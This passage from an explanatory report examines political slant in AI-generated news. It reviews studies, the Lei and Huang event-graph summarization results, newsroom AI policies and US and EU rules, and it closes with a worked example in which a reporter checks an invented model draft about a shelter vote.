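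AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* notes that the *Post* limited the models' answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side, and reached the models through their programming interfaces instead of the companies' apps. But Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90% of its answers under the same limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain the one-sided answers.

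The test also included Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. A developer's stated political aim is therefore poor evidence of how its model behaves.

Newsrooms that build their own tools have another reason not to rely on the published scores. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its app, but customers who use the programming interface can set up the model as they like, so a newspaper's drafting tool may lack the instructions that helped produce the score. The newspaper can run its own paired test with the requests its reporters make, which takes some staff time and a few hundred generated texts.

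### Changing what the model receives

The easiest change to the input is to leave out information about the reader. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, Princeton University, 2026) describes an experiment with 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Each user asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told whether memory was on, rated the answers from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans).

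With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. The preliminary analysis found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasized. An effect this small would hardly matter in one answer, but a service used by millions could give the two parties' voters slightly different news. Turning memory off removes the shift, but the user then has to repeat useful facts, such as which state they vote in.

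Giving the model several sources from different sides addresses a larger problem, which is that a story based on one article omits whatever that article left out. This requires paying for licenses to paywalled articles and taking the time to choose which articles to use. Two articles with opposite slants can still omit the same fact. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper both covered the Eastmere vote without interviewing anyone who lives in the shelter, a summary of the two articles would leave the residents out too.

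The first source tends to have more influence, so the system should not always list the sources in the same order. Shuffling them at random costs nothing, but it only evens out the advantage over many stories, and any one story will still be closer to whichever article came first. A more thorough method is to generate several versions with the sources in different orders and keep the facts that appear in most of them. Five sources can be ordered in 120 ways, but five versions are enough to put each source first once. That means paying for five drafts and having someone compare them.

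Hiding outlet names removes another cue that affects models' judgments. A program can replace the names with "Source A" and "Source B", then restore them after the model has written the story, so that readers still see who reported what. But the model can then no longer give less weight to an unreliable outlet, so an editor has to reject sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon* before the program hides the names.

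### A graph of events across articles

A model can receive articles from every side and still copy one side's account. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by showing the model which events the articles share and which appear in only one. They used groups of three American political articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Each group came with a neutral summary by an expert. The method has five steps:

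1. A program finds the events in each article, usually by a single word such as "blocked" or "protect".
2. It labels any moral judgment that the article attaches to an event, using ten categories such as care, harm, fairness and subversion.
3. It links the events within each article, recording which came first, which caused another, which formed part of a larger event, and which words refer to the same event.
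4. It links mentions of the same event in different articles. An event without such a link is in one article only, which may be a sign of selective reporting.
5. The language model receives the events and links as two tables, along with the articles, and writes a summary.

For two open models, Llama 2 and LED, the researchers also turned the graph into numbers that the model could process directly, and trained the system on 2,452 groups of articles. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they used a simpler version that asked the model to identify the events and links itself before writing. They then scored summaries of 307 other groups for polarization and arousal, which are intended to measure informational bias and emotional wording respectively. Lower scores are better on both measures.

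| System | Polarization | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.9 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 with graph | 31.8 | 3.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 5.52 |
| GPT-3.5 with one example, no graph | 44.3 | 4.08 |
| GPT-3.5 with graph | 32.4 | 3.62 |
| Llama 2 | 30.3 | 2.81 |
| Llama 2 with graph | 27.9 | 2.46 |

The graph cut GPT-4's polarization score by more than half, but lowered Llama 2's by only 8%. Showing GPT-3.5 a single example of three articles and a neutral summary, without the graph, achieved about three-quarters of the graph's improvement. A newsroom could therefore get much of the benefit by adding one good example to its prompt.

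The fourth step, linking the articles to each other, was apparently the most useful part of the graph. With only those links, Llama 2's polarization score fell to 28.2, close to the 27.9 it reached with the full graph. Fan and colleagues' annotators also compared articles when they were unsure about a detail, and an editor can do the same by hand, reading two articles side by side.

Human raters also preferred the summaries that used the graph. Llama 2's ratings out of 100 rose from 83 to 91 for avoiding lexical bias, from 85 to 90 for avoiding informational bias, and from 68 to 84 for avoiding invented content. The ratings look like percentages of about 40 summaries per system, so the gain on informational bias may amount to only two summaries. GPT-4 without the graph scored lower on avoiding both kinds of bias (81 and 79) but highest on avoiding invented content (90).

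One of Lei and Huang's examples is a reason for caution, because the summary written with the graph was more neutral but contained an error. The three articles concern a court's refusal in 2017 to restore Donald Trump's ban on travelers from seven countries. Without the graph, Llama 2 left out the refusal and repeated the left-leaning article's charge that Trump had challenged a constitutional check on his power. With the graph, it dropped the charge but reported that a federal court had both blocked the ban and denied the request to reinstate it. In fact, a judge in Seattle had blocked the ban, and an appeals court in San Francisco refused to restore it. The summary written without the graph had correctly mentioned the judge in Seattle, but Lei and Huang counted this as an invention because it didn't match the articles.

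The full method needs several trained programs, and Lei and Huang acknowledge that theirs often missed implicit links in a text. Their system accepted at most 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) across all three articles. The models are old, and current ones might gain less from the method.

### Telling the model to be neutral

An instruction to be neutral takes one sentence and usually reduces the bias, judging by the study that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes and by the centrist summaries in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment.

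But neutral wording can also hide whether a claim is true, so the instruction may produce something like the third Eastmere report, which left out the police records. It is probably safer to ask for the methods of a careful reporter than for a neutral tone. An instruction of this kind might read:

> Name the person who holds each opinion. If a document settles a disagreement about facts, report what it shows. Do not add background that is not in the sources. After the story, list anyone it criticizes whose reply is missing.

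None of the studies above compared such instructions with a plain request for neutrality. The instructions also take more effort to check, because an editor can judge tone at a glance but has to open the sources to see whether the model followed the rest of them.

### Replacing loaded words

Automatic rewriting of biased sentences is older than ChatGPT. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2020) collected about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each showing a sentence before and after an editor changed it to make it more neutral. In one pair, an author's books "revealing" a world conspiracy became books "alleging" one.

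In one of their two systems, a detector estimated how likely each word was to be subjective, and a second program then rewrote the sentence, focusing on the words rated most likely. On sentences where the Wikipedia editor had changed a single word, the system made the same change a little less than half the time. That figure understates its success, because several replacements can be equally good. Current language models can do the same job with an ordinary request, so the work is now mainly of historical interest.

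Word replacement still works only on loaded words. It would fix the first Eastmere report but not the second, which has none. A program that sees only the text cannot restore a missing fact. Most of the biased passages in Fan and colleagues' collection were informational, so even a perfect word editor would have left most of the bias in place.

Using a detector to replace biased wording can also do harm, because it might well change "falsely claimed" to "said" even if the reporter had established that the claim was false.

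### A second model and a human editor

A second model can review a draft before a person does. This is cheap and quick, but such models often miss mild slant, especially in text from models with the same tendencies. They should be more useful for narrow tasks with a clear answer. For example, a model can list every fact in the sources that is missing from the story, and an editor can decide which ones matter. An ordinary program can check quotations without a model by searching the interview notes for the exact words. Both methods produce false alarms, for example when a reporter has properly shortened a quotation.

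Of these remedies, only a human editor can find information that is in none of the sources, for example by phoning the shelter and asking to speak to a resident. Spending 20 minutes on each of 20 generated stories takes six hours and 40 minutes, and a publisher that adopted AI to save money will be tempted to allow less. An editor reading quickly would catch "rammed through" but not a missing petition or a changed quotation. None of the studies above measured how much slant editors remove from generated news under normal deadlines, so readers can infer little about the result from the usual promise that "a human reviews everything".

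### What newsroom policies require

Large news organizations mostly rely on human review. In *Standards around generative AI* (2023), the Associated Press told its staff to treat anything from a generative tool as "unvetted source material" and not to use such tools to create publishable content. The rule is strict and describes generated text well, since a model's draft, like a tip from a stranger, has not been verified.

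In May 2024 *The New York Times* published principles that allow generative AI as a tool under journalists' supervision. Semafor reported in February 2025 that the newspaper had approved several AI tools for newsroom tasks such as summaries and suggested edits, but had told staff not to use AI to draft or significantly revise an article. The BBC went further in June 2025 and announced two trials. In one, journalists use a single approved prompt to produce short "At a glance" summaries, which they then check. In the other, an AI tool rewrites local reporters' stories in the BBC's style, and a senior journalist reviews each one.

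The single approved prompt is sensible because it keeps individual reporters from slanting summaries through their own prompts and lets the BBC test one prompt thoroughly. Its drawback is that any slant in the prompt affects every summary. All three organizations have large staffs, but Russell and colleagues found much more generated text at small newspapers, which have fewer people to review it. The best-known rules therefore probably don't cover the newsrooms where readers need them most.

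### American and European rules

The United States government regulates the political slant of AI only through its own purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. That October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was unclear how a company could comply. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

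The order does not apply to newspapers or to the public's use of chatbots, but it could affect both because developers sell much the same models to everyone. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's publicity for its even-handedness test with the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Whether this pressure reduces bias depends on who defines neutrality. The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the left, and it gives no example from the right. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right. Developers could avoid this by testing for slant in both directions, but the order gives them more reason to worry about slant to the left.

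The European Union regulates disclosure instead of slant. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty, with fines for most companies of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Publishers are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

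Most generated articles at newspapers with working editors will probably qualify for the exception. Labels tend to lower readers' trust, so the exception usefully gives publishers a reason to review their text. But a publisher can qualify without checking for slant, and a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the story or an editor approved a generated one. The labeling requirement mainly affects sites that publish generated news with no editor in charge, and those sites may be the least likely to obey it.

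### Checking one story

Suppose a reporter in Eastmere gives a model her notes on the shelter vote. They contain the council's minutes, the police records, and interviews with the mayor, the hospital manager and the petition's organizer. The model returns this invented draft:

> Eastmere's council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to extend its $1.2 million shelter for asylum seekers despite mounting opposition. The shelter houses 80 people, most of them young men. Critics say thefts nearby have risen, a claim the mayor disputes. The manager of the local hospital, where 11 residents work, called them "the best hires we ever made".

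She first compares every factual statement with her notes.

| Draft | Notes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The vote was 6–3 | Same in the minutes | Keep |
| A "$1.2 million shelter" | $1.2 million a year, for two more years | Correct |
| "Mounting opposition" | One petition with 900 signatures, no earlier figure | Replace with the number |
| "Most of them young men" | Nothing about age or sex | Delete |
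| "Critics say" thefts have risen | One person, the petition's organizer | Name her role |
| The mayor "disputes" this | Police records show a fall from 212 to 174 | Add the records |

Next she checks the quotation and finds that the draft made the hospital manager's praise stronger. His words were "the best hires we made this year", so she restores them.

Then she lists everyone with a stake in the story and marks whose views the draft includes. It quotes the hospital manager and paraphrases the mayor and the organizer, but it includes no resident of the shelter. No model could have supplied one, because her notes contain none. She calls the shelter and interviews a woman who lives there.

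To test for slant she might not notice herself, she changes "asylum seekers" to "homeless veterans" throughout the notes, leaves everything else alone, and has the model write ten drafts from each version. One draft of each would not be enough, because a model's wording varies from one attempt to the next.

| Feature of the draft | Asylum seekers | Homeless veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Describes opposition as growing or widespread | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
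| Mentions thefts before jobs at the hospital | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The first difference is probably too large to be due to chance, and the notes were otherwise identical, so the group must have affected what the model wrote. She now knows to remove such phrases from future drafts about the shelter. The second row shows no clear difference, so the order probably comes from her notes, and she can decide whether it suits the story. For a story about a dispute between parties, she would swap their names and positions in the same way.

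Finally she edits the draft:

> Eastmere's council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to keep the town's shelter for asylum seekers open for two more years, at $1.2 million a year. The organizer of a petition for closure, which has 900 signatures, said thefts nearby had risen. Police records show that nearby thefts fell from 212 to 174 in the shelter's first year, as the mayor pointed out. The shelter houses 80 people. Eleven of them work at the local hospital, whose manager called them "the best hires we made this year". One resident said she understood why people worried about thefts. "Someone took my bicycle in March," she said.

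The reporter could have written a story this short from her notes in less time than the check took. She doesn't need to repeat the swap for every story, and a newsroom could run it once a month on its most common subjects. But she does need to compare every story with her notes and make a call like the one to the shelter, because the facts that could be wrong and the people who could be left out differ each time.
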